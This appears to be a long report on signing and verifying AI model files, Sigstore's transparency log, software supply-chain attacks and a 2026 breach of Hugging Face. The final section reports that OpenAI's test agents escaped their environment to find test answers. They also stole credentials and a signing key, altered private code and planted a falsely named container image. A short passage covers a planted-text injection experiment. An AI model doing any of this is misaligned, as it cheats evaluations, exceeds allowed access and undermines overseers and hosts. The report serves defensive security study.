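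OMS uses Sigstore's file layout for all of its key arrangements, so the ".sigstore" ending on the signature file in NVIDIA's instructions doesn't show that the signature is in Sigstore's public log. Sigstore describes log entries only for signatures made with a Sigstore identity. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* draws the same distinction. NVIDIA's instructions include a certificate check but don't mention a log. The company may still record its signatures in one. If it doesn't, a thief who used NVIDIA's key to sign a backdoored model for a single customer would leave no public trace.

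IBM and Red Hat separate the files from the trust anchor more clearly. IBM's *Signature verification*, which covers its Granite models, tells users to look for a particular IBM email address, confirmed by IBM's own login service. An attacker who broke into the hub hosting the files would still have to log in as IBM to make a signature that passes this check. Red Hat distributes Granite models as container images, a standard way of packaging software, and signs them with a different Sigstore tool. Users get the key from Red Hat's Customer Portal and the image from its registry. One administrator could conceivably control both, but an attacker who broke into the registry alone couldn't replace the key.

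### Who signs models

Google has tried out model signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says the work "integrated" OMS into Kaggle, but then describes a prototype and an experiment. HiddenLayer describes Kaggle as "actively adopting" the format. Neither gives the number of signed models, so it is hard to know how far adoption on Kaggle has progressed.

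In the prototype, Kaggle automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account identity, and Sigstore's log records the signature. Publishers have to do almost nothing. But a thief with a publisher's password could also get a valid signature, and an intruder who controlled Kaggle's login system could sign as any publisher. The log entries would at least help to reconstruct what happened.

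| Publisher or hub | What carries a signature | Date of the evidence | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Every model it publishes in NGC | March 2025 onwards | A certificate from NGC |
| IBM | Granite models, as an experiment | October 2025 or later | An IBM login identity |
| Red Hat | Granite container images | 2025 | A key from the Customer Portal |
| Kaggle | Models in a prototype | July 2025 | The uploader's Kaggle identity |
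| Hugging Face | About 1,240 of 2.02 million commits | 2023 | The hub's own "verified" label |

Hugging Face also has an older signing method, which lets publishers sign each commit, or recorded change to a repository. Meiklejohn and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of models on the hub use it, citing two studies. One of them, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), counted commits in about 100,000 freely downloadable models with at least five commits each. In 2023, publishers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits, or 0.06%, and Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid. Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys and declined to share them with the researchers, so they couldn't find out why the other signatures had failed.

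These figures are old, and the hub has grown since. The researchers found about 560,000 models from before 2024, while *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) started from 1,922,385. The figures also don't measure how many publishers use OMS. An OMS signature is a file in the repository and doesn't require a signed commit, so a publisher could sign every release with OMS and still appear in the study as signing nothing.

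Signing is more common in ordinary software. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits. GitHub automatically signs changes that people make through its website, which may account for many of these signatures.

It is harder to tell whether the main publishers of open-weight models sign their releases. CoSAI says industry partners have adopted OMS, but NVIDIA is the only one it describes. Maruseac and colleagues thank people at Meta and Microsoft, among others, for their help with the format, but that doesn't show that either company signs its releases. To find out, someone would have to check the repositories of Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others for signatures and test whether they verify.

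Even when the original developer signs a model, many people run a quantized copy made by somebody else. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for such copies. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none included enough detail about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it and expect exactly the same bytes. The person who made the copy can sign it, but users couldn't tell from that signature whether the copy faithfully represents the original.

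This seems fixable. Liu and Tsai took four repositories that disclosed most of the recipe, supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the missing precision for each part, and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a signed record with the digests of the original and the quantized copy and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Liu and Tsai point out that an attacker could make a small, targeted change that stays within the permitted error, so repeating the conversion is the stronger test. Neither method helps if the original weights are themselves malicious, because an attacker can design weights that behave well at full precision and badly after an honest conversion.

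### Checking signatures when a model loads

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, an open-source platform that companies use to run models on their own servers. KServe usually downloads a model from a storage service or hub and passes it to the server without verifying it. Kliukovkin reports that checking signatures at this stage "remains manual". An add-on from Sigstore, which Red Hat also distributes, can check them, but only on the parts of the system that an operator has labelled.

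Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe check signatures itself, and the proposal was still under review in July 2026. KServe would refuse to start the model after any error, including a missing signature, because an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise delete the signature. The attacker could therefore stop the model from starting, but Kliukovkin considers this the right trade-off.

The proposal specifies the expected model name and, if possible, the version, to guard against rollback and the substitution of another model from the same publisher. Another program with access to the same folder could still change the files after the check but before the server reads them.

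Hashing a model as it downloads adds little time. On Kliukovkin's test machine, a 140-gigabyte model took 37 minutes to download, and hashing it during the download added less than 0.1% to that time. Hashing it afterwards brought the total to 57 minutes, because the computer had to read the whole model from disk again. The signature check adds some time that Kliukovkin did not measure, but this doesn't grow with the size of the model.

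NVIDIA's NIM software automatically verifies the checksums of its downloads but leaves users to verify the signature. NVIDIA doesn't explain where NIM gets the expected checksums. If they come with the software, they could reveal a later change to the model files, but if NIM downloads them from NGC with the model, an intruder there could change both. Other loading tools can call Sigstore's library to verify models automatically, but this doesn't show that any particular tool does so by default.

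CoSAI's voluntary guidance recommends that publishers sign models as early as possible, and at the latest when they store them in a hub. Hubs should check signatures between upload and download, and users should check them right after downloading and ideally again just before loading the model into memory. CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity. At the first, publishers sign the model files. At the second, signatures also link each model to the ones it came from. At the third, publishers also sign claims about training and test results, which other organisations' software can check automatically. NVIDIA's published procedure corresponds to the first level.

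### Tampering before signing

A valid signature shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not whether they already contained backdoors. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, after training, optimisation and packaging. If a malicious employee alters the weights between training and signing, the manifest will contain the digest of the altered weights, and every user's check will succeed.

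CoSAI proposes signing a model at the end of training and again at publication. If the model should not have changed in between, any difference between the two manifests is suspicious. But optimisation after training also changes the weights, so the publisher would have to sign the result of each step and record what the step did. An attacker would then need to interfere with one of those steps or sign a false record.

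Signing earlier still leaves the training itself unprotected. Google (2025) argues that signing during training and checking the signature before every use would let each user trust the model, but this relies on the large assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Google's argument also doesn't cover poisoned training data.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) reports an experiment on the same weakness in a different setting, where one AI agent extracts a list of requirements from a text, signs it and passes it to other agents. The experimenters planted a misleading line in the text before the first agent read it. With the model gpt-oss-20b, the share of runs with unsafe results rose from 11.1% to 63.9%. In all 23 unsafe runs, the list already contained the error when it was signed, so the signature only protected the faulty list from later changes. The paper proposes taking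 requirements only from authenticated sources or having someone check the list before signing. A model publisher could likewise test the final files before signing them.

Such tests can miss a well-hidden backdoor, and publishing more about the training wouldn't let users rule one out. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) considers models whose developers release the weights, training data and training code. Users can check the digests and signatures of all three, but they can't confirm that the data and code produced the weights, because training usually gives slightly different weights each time and very few organisations could afford to repeat it. Even if users could confirm this, a backdoor may need only a few poisoned documents in a dataset far too large to inspect. If someone found a backdoor, the developer could plausibly say that an outsider had planted the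 documents.

A signature on a backdoored model is good evidence of which company released it, so signing seems more likely to expose producers to legal claims than to make them "immune to claims of negligence or liability", as CoSAI says it does.

### Whether signing should come first

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that model hubs should adopt signing now, because attackers already exploit the way people share open models. In their view, the most reasonable opposing argument is that other problems with open models are more urgent, that the tools and the field are still changing too quickly, and that any workable solution would cost too much.

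The timings of hashing and signing largely resolve the objection about overhead. To address the objection that the tools are unstable, Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest building signing into hubs rather than the underlying software frameworks. The concern about instability still has some basis. Sigstore's signing library carried the label "Alpha" in October 2025, six months after its first stable version, and IBM warns users that its signing feature may change in ways that break existing setups.

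The point about urgency is harder to answer. Signing does nothing to prevent poisoned training data, and does little to stop impostors like the one that copied OpenAI's page on Hugging Face in May 2026. A hub with one security engineer to spare might prevent more harm this year by scanning uploads for malware and cancelling leaked access tokens than by adding signing.

The best argument for signing early is that other defences depend on it. A malware scan or safety test is useful to someone only if it applies to the files they have, which a signed manifest can establish. For this reason, CoSAI suggests that publishers include test results in the signed record. Signing is also difficult to do after an attack, because a publisher that never signed its releases may struggle to prove which files were genuine.

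Evidence from other software suggests that most publishers won't start signing voluntarily. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* found no statistically significant change in signing after the SolarWinds attack became public, in any of the three registries it tested. Maven Central, which distributes Java software, requires signatures. In 2023, 97.1% of its files were signed, though only 72.9% of those signatures were valid. Docker Hub, which distributes container images, offers a tool that makes signing errors almost impossible but doesn't require anyone to use it. All of its signatures were valid, but only 1.0% of its releases were signed.

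To make signatures both common and valid, a model hub could require them and generate them for its publishers, as Kaggle's prototype does. Publishers would then depend on the hub's login system, and an intruder who controlled it could sign models in their names.

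## Sigstore's public log and the Ultralytics compromise

Sigstore is the open-source project behind the login-based signatures that IBM uses. It records them in a public log called Rekor, where a publisher can look for signatures it didn't make. In December 2024, an attack on the AI company Ultralytics left useful evidence in the log, but the log did not stop people from installing the malware.

### From web certificates to software

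Browsers recognise websites by their certificates, which are issued by companies called certificate authorities. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, an authority in the Netherlands, and made certificates for sites they didn't own, including Google's. Browsers trusted DigiNotar, so they accepted the certificates. Google had no list of the certificates that authorities had issued in its name, so it had no routine way to notice the fake ones.

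Certificate Transparency grew out of the break-in and supplies such a list through public logs, where authorities enter the certificates they issue. Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that a logged certificate may still be bad. The owner can use the log to find a bad certificate and, because the authority signed it, hold the authority to account.

Sigstore applied the same idea to software after the SolarWinds attack of 2020. Checks on newer logs are also stricter. A browser usually accepts a log's signed promise to add a certificate, but Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, points out that users of newer logs check proof that the entry has already been added.

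### One signature from login to verification

Suppose the publisher of the toy model signs as release@example.com.

1. The publisher's software generates a temporary key pair.
2. The publisher logs in with an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, which returns a token confirming the address. The token follows a standard called OpenID Connect, or OIDC.
3. The software sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. It also sends a small signature to show that it holds the private key. Fulcio returns a certificate that ties the key to the address for about ten minutes.
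4. The software signs the model's manifest with the private key.
5. It sends the manifest's digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, which adds an entry and returns a proof that the entry is in the log.
6. It stores the signature, certificate and proof in a bundle beside the model and throws the private key away.

A user's software later checks that the certificate came from Fulcio and names release@example.com, that the signature matches the files, and that the proof from Rekor is valid. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that these checks add about 6 milliseconds to the time it takes to hash the model. The computer can be offline, because the bundle contains everything the software needs except Sigstore's public keys.

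The certificate expires after ten minutes, but people may download the model for years, so their software needs a reliable record of when the model was signed. Version 1 of Rekor supplies a signed timestamp, and version 2 relies on a separate timestamp service. Without a timestamp, someone who recovered the discarded key a year later could pretend to have used it during those ten minutes.

The publisher has no permanent key to steal, but, as in Kaggle's prototype, a stolen login is enough to sign a model.

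The log also does not record how a file reached the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a publisher uploads one signed file to two package registries, the signatures are identical. A user who downloads the toy model from an unofficial copy of its page will see the same valid signature as everyone else, which is fine as long as the files are genuine and up to date.

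### How the log proves what it contains

Rekor arranges its entries in a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. Take a log with four entries. The software hashes each one to get h1, h2, h3 and h4, then hashes the results in pairs until one digest is left:

a = H(h1, h2)

b = H(h3, h4)

root = H(a, b)

The log's operator signs a checkpoint containing the number of entries and the root. If the operator later alters the second entry, h2 changes, so a and the root change too, and the log no longer matches the checkpoints people have saved.

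An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For the third entry, the proof consists of h4 and a. The user's software can check the proof without the other entries. It computes h3 from the entry, combines h3 with h4 to get b, combines a with b, and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint.

The proof stays short because doubling the log adds only one digest to it. For a log of 2^30 entries, or about 1.07 billion, the proof contains 30 digests of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A user recomputing the root from the digests of all the entries would have to download about 34 gigabytes. This difference matters for a log as large as Rekor, Sigstore's public log. *Client statistics*, a running record of Sigstore's traffic, notes that Rekor gained 18 million entries in one week of autumn 2025. At that rate, a new log would reach 2^30 entries in about 14 months.

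A consistency proof shows that entries have been added to a log without changing or removing earlier ones. Suppose a user saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The log supplies one digest, c, that covers entries five to eight. The user's software computes H(old root, c) and compares it with the new root. If the operator had changed or removed any of the first four entries, the two values would not match. Logs of other sizes usually need more digests, but a proof for a log of 2^30 entries needs at most 31.

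### Split views and witnesses

These proofs don't protect a user who sees only one version of the log. Suppose an intruder has stolen the publisher's login and Rekor's signing key. The intruder signs altered weights for the toy model and keeps two versions of the log, showing the one with the new signature to one government ministry and the one without it to everyone else.

The ministry's software receives a valid inclusion proof and a validly signed checkpoint from one copy of the log, while the publisher reads the other copy and finds nothing wrong. Both copies can keep growing, with valid consistency proofs, as long as the intruder shows each party only its own copy. This is called a split view, and the ministry can discover it only by comparing checkpoints with someone who saw the other copy.

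Witnesses make that comparison automatically. A witness is an outside party that records the last checkpoint it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. An honest witness that has signed a checkpoint from the public copy will refuse to sign one from the ministry's copy. The ministry's software can then reject any checkpoint that lacks witness signatures. The publisher has to reject unsigned checkpoints too, or the intruder could show the ministry's copy to the witnesses and the harmless one to the publisher.

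The number of signatures that users require makes a big difference. Suppose there are n witnesses and users require k signatures. To pass off two conflicting logs, the intruder needs 2k signatures in total. An honest witness supplies one at most, and a dishonest witness supplies two, so the number of dishonest witnesses d must satisfy

n + d ≥ 2k, or d ≥ 2k − n

With five witnesses, this gives:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
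|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

Requiring two signatures out of five doesn't help, because the intruder can show one copy to two honest witnesses and the other copy to two more. Requiring four looks like the best choice, although new signatures could not be verified if two witnesses failed at once.

*Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* also points out that when software contacts witnesses directly, an attacker who controls the user's network can block the honest ones and leave only a dishonest one reachable. If the software instead has a built-in list of witnesses and refuses to continue without enough signatures, blocking them makes the check fail, though somebody still has to choose the list. If a split view is discovered, the two signed checkpoints prove that the log's operator cheated or lost control of the key, and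 anyone can publish them.

### Whether Rekor has outside witnesses

Sigstore has built the software for witnessing, but it has not named any outside witness whose signature users must have. In October 2025, Sigstore announced the redesigned log in *Rekor v2 GA* and promised that witnessing would come "soon". It then listed "Enable log witnessing" among the changes in version 2.0.1, released on 10 November 2025.

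This protects users only if outside parties run witnesses for the public log and users' software has a list of the witnesses whose signatures to require. In a discussion saved in December 2025, Sigstore's maintainers had not settled how to distribute that list. One of them, who posts as haydentherapper, wanted to put it among Sigstore's root settings, which several keyholders must approve. Otherwise, the log's operator could quietly cut the list to a single witness it controls. Another maintainer thought users' software should set the policy.

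Google runs witnesses for this kind of log, but in April 2026 it listed only development and staging witnesses and was still preparing one for production.

Most signatures don't go into the new log. Sigstore's *Rekor evolution* announced a change of plan, with version 1 remaining the default "for the foreseeable future" and version 2 optional. Sigstore wants to avoid disrupting users twice, since version 2 and the coming switch to quantum-resistant cryptography both require changes to their software.

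Users should therefore assume for now that whoever controls Rekor could show them a different log from everyone else's. For most publishers, this is a smaller worry than a stolen login. A split view requires both control of Rekor and a way to sign in the publisher's name. A thief with a stolen login doesn't need to control Rekor if the publisher never checks the log.

### The case for logging model signatures

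Meiklejohn and colleagues want model publishers to record their signatures in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. They chose Sigstore over several alternatives because it is mature, has a public log and is flexible about formats and keys. Among the alternatives, the Notary Project signs software without a public log, and Sigsum has a log but leaves publishers to manage their own keys.

They expect the log to assure users that they have the same version as everyone else, and to expose forged releases if publishers monitor it.

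Even without a split view, the log does not fully guarantee that everyone has the same version. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, not that it is the only entry for that version. A thief with the publisher's login could sign an altered "version 2" and send it to the ministry while the genuine version 2 stays on the hub, and both would have valid proofs. Someone would have to notice that the log held two signatures for version 2 instead of one.

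The Go programming language's package log handles this better. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that the log stores the digest of every version of every package, and the download tool compares what it receives with that list. A model hub could offer a similar lookup, so a user's software could look up "toy model, version 2" and should find exactly one digest.

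Rekor relies on monitors to check new entries for unexpected ones. Trail of Bits, a security company, has been improving rekor-monitor, a free program that checks that existing log entries haven't been changed or removed and searches new ones for a publisher's identity. Anyone with a GitHub repository can run it. In December 2025, Trail of Bits described a possible next step, a hosted service where publishers could sign up for alerts.

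NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that the AICR software project could not, in practice, monitor the default log for signatures made under its name that didn't belong to a real release. Version 1 of Rekor can't search by the kind of identity AICR uses, an automated release process rather than an email address. The team would have had to read every entry, and its scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Publishers who sign with an email address can use version 1's search index, although Sigstore describes it as a best-effort service.

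AICR moved to version 2 of the log, which lets monitors download entries in batches of 256. Scanning became about a hundred times faster, and one process can keep up with new entries. But AICR's verification tool accepts signatures recorded in either version, so a thief who could sign as AICR might use version 1, which the new monitor doesn't scan. NVIDIA could prevent this by having the tool reject version 1 entries for recent releases. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* announced a searchable copy of the public log for researchers, which might help publishers cover the older version if the copy is complete and up to date.

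### What happened at Ultralytics

Ultralytics publishes a widely used Python library for models that recognise objects in images. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, attackers got malicious code into four releases of the library on PyPI, the main hub for Python packages. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) identified the code as XMRig, a program that uses the victim's computer to generate cryptocurrency. The attackers did not change the weights of any model.

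The library's developers used trusted publishing. Ordinarily, a developer uploads a package with a token, a long password that works until somebody cancels it. With trusted publishing, the project names an automated workflow on a service such as GitHub, and PyPI gives that workflow a credential that soon expires. PyPI can then attach a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which workflow uploaded the file, and the signature goes into Rekor.

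These attestations had been generally available on PyPI for only a few weeks. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that PyPI used to accept a different kind of signature but dropped it because few publishers used it and outsiders couldn't verify many of the signatures.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes two rounds of attack. The attackers first tampered with a cache, a store of files that GitHub's build system reuses. Ultralytics' own workflow then built the malicious code into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, uploaded them and produced valid attestations. In the second round, the attackers used an old PyPI token that Ultralytics had never cancelled to upload versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly, without attestations.

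The attestations helped investigators narrow their search. PyPI's staff and outside researchers could see from them that the first releases had come through the workflow, so the malicious code had to be either in the source code or added during the build. This eventually led them to the cache. The later releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository, which pointed to a stolen token.

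Users got much less from the attestations. PyPI noted that installation tools were not yet using them to check where a package should come from. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), version 8.3.41 appeared at 20:51 UTC on 4 December and stayed up for about 12 hours. Version 8.3.42 was available for an hour the next day, and 8.3.45 for about eight hours on 7 December.

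Several defences would have helped with one round and not the other:

| | 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Who uploaded it | Ultralytics' own workflow | The attackers, with an old token |
| Attestation | Valid | None |
| What a Rekor monitor would find | An entry from the usual workflow | Nothing |
| Result of requiring an attestation | Accepted | Rejected |

A monitor would not have detected the token uploads, because they created no log entries. It could have alerted Ultralytics to the first round of uploads, but the alert would have shown the correct workflow. Developers expecting a release at that time would have had no reason to worry.

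Building the package twice is a more promising defence against a poisoned cache. Nesbitt describes in-toto, a system in which each step of a build produces a signed record of its inputs and outputs. A project can require two independent builders to produce the same output from the same source. If only one of them used the poisoned cache, the digests would differ. Publishers of quantized models could do this, since Liu and Tsai reproduced most of the files they tried, bit for bit. It wouldn't work for most training runs, because repeating a run rarely produces the same weights.

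GitHub made this attack harder in June 2026, when it stopped less trusted workflows from changing the cache they share with others. PyPI planned to deal with tokens that sit unused after a project adopts trusted publishing.

### Whether to reject releases with weaker evidence

The missing attestations on versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 suggest a simple rule of refusing any release with weaker evidence than earlier ones. In November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages from the npm registry, added this rule as an optional setting. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested how well it works.

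The setting blocked the latest version of 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. Most of these were legitimate releases. One security fix that a developer had published by hand caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. The setting may therefore keep people from installing a fix they need.

The rule would also have missed most attacks, because it can notice a drop in evidence only if an earlier release had some, and just 17.5% of the attacked packages in Santos-Grueiro's census did. In a separate set of 41 malicious releases, pnpm would have flagged 17. The attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding evidence of their own, because the rule compares the kind of evidence and ignores whose workflow produced it.

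Checking the signer's exact identity produced too many alerts. It flagged 75.8% of packages with at least two releases signed this way, largely because the certificate names the source code's branch or tag, which often changes between releases.

Waiting before installing new releases worked better than either. A strict rule against installing anything less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41 malicious releases. It would also have protected users from the three Ultralytics versions whose removal times Snyk gives. The delay only helps if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime, and it also holds back urgent fixes.

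Model publishers could do better than most software projects here, because they make fewer releases. A publisher can announce that it signs every release after a certain date and state the exact signing identity to expect. Users then wouldn't have to guess from past behaviour whether a missing signature is suspicious. The announcement should be somewhere that a person who steals the upload token can't edit it.

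### Attacks on trusted publishing in 2026

Provenance has become fairly common in ordinary software. In Santos-Grueiro's samples of regularly updated packages, 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages had it for at least one release. npm has generated it automatically for trusted publishing since July 2025. It lets users verify where and how a package was built, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). Attackers have responded by publishing malware through the approved workflow or something that passes for it.

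In May 2026, an attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, led to more than 160 malicious package versions. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud compromises the TanStack ecosystem* reports that every team member used two-factor login and the project used trusted publishing, but the attacker obtained a valid publishing credential. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

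BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes an attack on Red Hat on 1 June. The attackers took over a maintainer's account and put a fake release workflow on temporary branches, which are separate working copies of the source code. They published more than 30 packages without touching the protected main branch, and npm accepted the packages because their provenance was valid. That provenance may still have contained a usable warning, since the signing certificate normally names the branch. A rule that accepted releases only from the main branch might have caught the attack. If a project always releases from the same branch, such a rule would cause far fewer false alarms than requiring the whole identity to stay the same.

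In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security revealed a flaw, which it called SlugFest, in how npm recognised trusted publishers. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, a project provides its GitHub account name, repository name and workflow filename. Bloom found that some packages still trusted repository names that their owners had abandoned. Anyone could claim such a name on GitHub, add a workflow with the right filename and publish to the package. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports more than 1,500 such packages with 10 million downloads.

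Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, traces the problem to npm's use of a repository's name instead of its ID. A new owner can take over an old name but gets a different ID. GitHub, which runs npm, responded by adding a time limit. Smith (2026), in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*, explains that a trusted publisher setting stops working if the project doesn't successfully publish with it within 48 hours of setting it up. npm also now rejects releases triggered by a comment on a repository.

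The time limit removes settings that people created and forgot. By itself, it doesn't protect a project that published successfully for years and then gave up its repository name. npm would also need to check the ID to cover that case. A log is also of limited use here, because an attacker who claimed the old name could get an entry with exactly the repository name that users expect, and the previous owner may have stopped watching for it long ago.

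A model publisher faces the same risk if its users check for a repository name. It should keep control of old names and, where the software allows, tell users to check the permanent ID.

### Which attacks on models a log would expose

A log is most useful for protecting models against a thief who signs in the publisher's name, because signing creates an entry that the publisher can recognise as false. It helps much less when the attacker doesn't need a new signature.

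| Threat | What a public log adds |
|---|---|
| Mirror tampering | Little, because the signature check already fails |
| Stolen publisher account | An unexpected entry if the thief can also sign, but none if the thief only uploads files |
| Compromised hub | An unexpected entry if the hub's login system lets the intruder sign as the publisher |
| Insider change | A dated record of which identity signed the release |
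| Targeted copy | An extra entry that the publisher can find, unless there is a split view |
| Impostor name | The impostor's login, which helps only users who know the right one |
| Rollback to an old version | Evidence that a newer version exists, if the user's software looks for it |
| Tampering before signing | A record of the altered release, with a valid signature |
| Substitution at serving | Nothing, because the server doesn't have to use the logged files |

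If nobody reads the log, most of these benefits disappear and users' software accepts the thief's model. The log may even make matters worse if people take an entry as a sign of approval. Software that requires a log entry still forces the thief to leave a record, but its users get no warning from that record.

A log can be useful later even if nobody reads it at first. PyPI's investigators relied on records that the Ultralytics workflow had created automatically before anyone knew about the attack. A publisher that starts monitoring late can search the old entries for signatures it never made and tell users which files to delete.

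## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and what hub metadata can prove

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which then had to work out whether they had altered any of the models it hosted. Hugging Face announced that its own software was "verified clean", but for public models it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. Anyone who had saved a model's digest before the attack could check that model themselves, while other users mostly had to rely on Hugging Face's statement.

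### What a hub records about a model

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository managed by Git, a program that tracks changes to files. Every recorded change, or commit, has a 40-character identifier. Git computes it as a digest of the files, the author's name, the date, the message and the previous commit's identifier, so changing any of these changes the identifier.

Git handles large files badly, so the repository holds a short text file in place of each weights file, which the hub stores separately. The text file contains the SHA-256 digest and size of the weights file. For the toy model, it would contain the digest that begins 3e23e816. Anyone who swaps the weights has to change this digest too, and that changes the commit identifier. The commit identifier therefore covers every file in the model and the history behind it.

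| Record | Who can write or change it |
|---|---|
| Commit identifier | Anyone with write access can add a commit, but changing an old one gives it a new identifier |
| Branch or tag, such as "main" or "v1.0" | Anyone with write access can point it at a different commit |
| Digest of a weights file | The uploader's software records it, and the hub displays it |
| Author and date of a commit | Whoever makes the commit can enter anything |
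| Account name and "verified" mark | The hub |
| Downloads and likes | The hub counts them, and outsiders can inflate them |

Git's identifiers use SHA-1, an older digest method than SHA-256. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. A dishonest publisher could conceivably use this method to prepare two versions with the same identifier in advance, but nobody has published a way to create a file that matches an identifier someone else has already fixed.

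A user can pin a model by giving its commit identifier when loading it. Without a pin, the software normally fetches whatever commit "main" currently points to. Suppose a user pinned the toy model on 1 July, and on 12 July a thief with the publisher's token uploaded altered weights. The upload would create a new commit, but the user would still get the old one. The thief may be able to delete the old version, but then the download would fail, which is better than silently loading the wrong weights.

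Pinning offers less protection if an intruder controls the hub, because the intruder can answer a request for the old commit with altered files. To detect this, the user's software has to recompute the digests and compare them with the pinned identifier. Git does this when it copies a repository, but a program that fetches single files over the web may not. Saving the SHA-256 digests of the weights as well is safer, since any hashing tool can check the weights against them.

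Users who pin a revision also miss security fixes until they move the pin. A model's configuration can load code from a second repository, which must be pinned separately.

### What the agents could reach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had got out of the test environment and gone to Hugging Face to look for the test answers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) dates their activity inside Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. The agents seem to have been trying to cheat on the test, not to sabotage anyone's model, but some of the access they gained would have been useful to a saboteur.

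The most direct route to a model was through its owner's account. According to OpenAI's August technical report, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and passed the credentials to other agents. Anyone with one of these credentials could upload new weights to the repositories it covered.

The agents also took a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, which let them make valid tokens. Delinea, which sells access controls, reports in *Every credential was a read* (2026) that the agents were seen using these tokens only to read their own private datasets. OpenAI describes a more serious use, in which an agent downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Both uses involved only reading. A forged token with write permission would be much more dangerous to models, because its holder could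 upload files in someone else's name.

On 13 July the agents also changed a private repository of Hugging Face's own source code and opened a draft request to merge the change. The request was closed, and the change never reached a release. If it had, the damage could have gone well beyond one model, because Hugging Face's software controls which files every user receives.

The agents seem not to have got into the hub's main database. Delinea reports that two attempts to connect to it timed out, and that the only database the agents entered belonged to a service that processes datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that they had written to it. OpenAI said in July that the models took test answers from Hugging Face's "production database", which sounds like the main one, but Delinea's account is more specific.

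The clearest case of tampering happened at OpenAI. Starting on 9 July, an agent tried to get its own container image into an internal store of downloaded software, under the name of an image that OpenAI's systems trusted, and it eventually succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that any other program ran the false image, but a program requesting the trusted image by name could have received the false one. A program that requested the trusted image by its digest and checked the result would have rejected the false one.

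### How Hugging Face checked its software and its models

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that the company hosts for users), and describes the company's container images and published packages as "verified clean". The second claim is stronger, because investigators can also find no evidence of tampering if they look in the wrong place.

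Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the container images and packages matched their expected digests. This is a proper test as long as the agents could not have edited the list of expected digests, but noze doesn't mention where Hugging Face kept that list.

The wording about models became firmer in the timeline's summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. According to the summary, the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, and no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages "were affected". Neither the summary nor noze's account explains how Hugging Face established this for the models.

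The company may have searched its logs for unexpected changes, which is reasonable, but such a search depends on how complete the logs are and how well investigators can read them. The agents had scrambled much of their traffic. noze reports that a simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that investigators found the rest after working out the scrambling method. A search for altered models could have missed some for the same reason.

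There is a similar problem with the source code. According to noze's account of the timeline, Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits or branches. But OpenAI describes an agent changing a private repository on a branch that was later deleted. Dubach words the finding more carefully, saying that no unauthorised change *shipped*, which is consistent with OpenAI's report. Dubach recommends separate sentences for what an intruder accessed, what it modified and what reached the public, because a single reassuring sentence tends to blur them.

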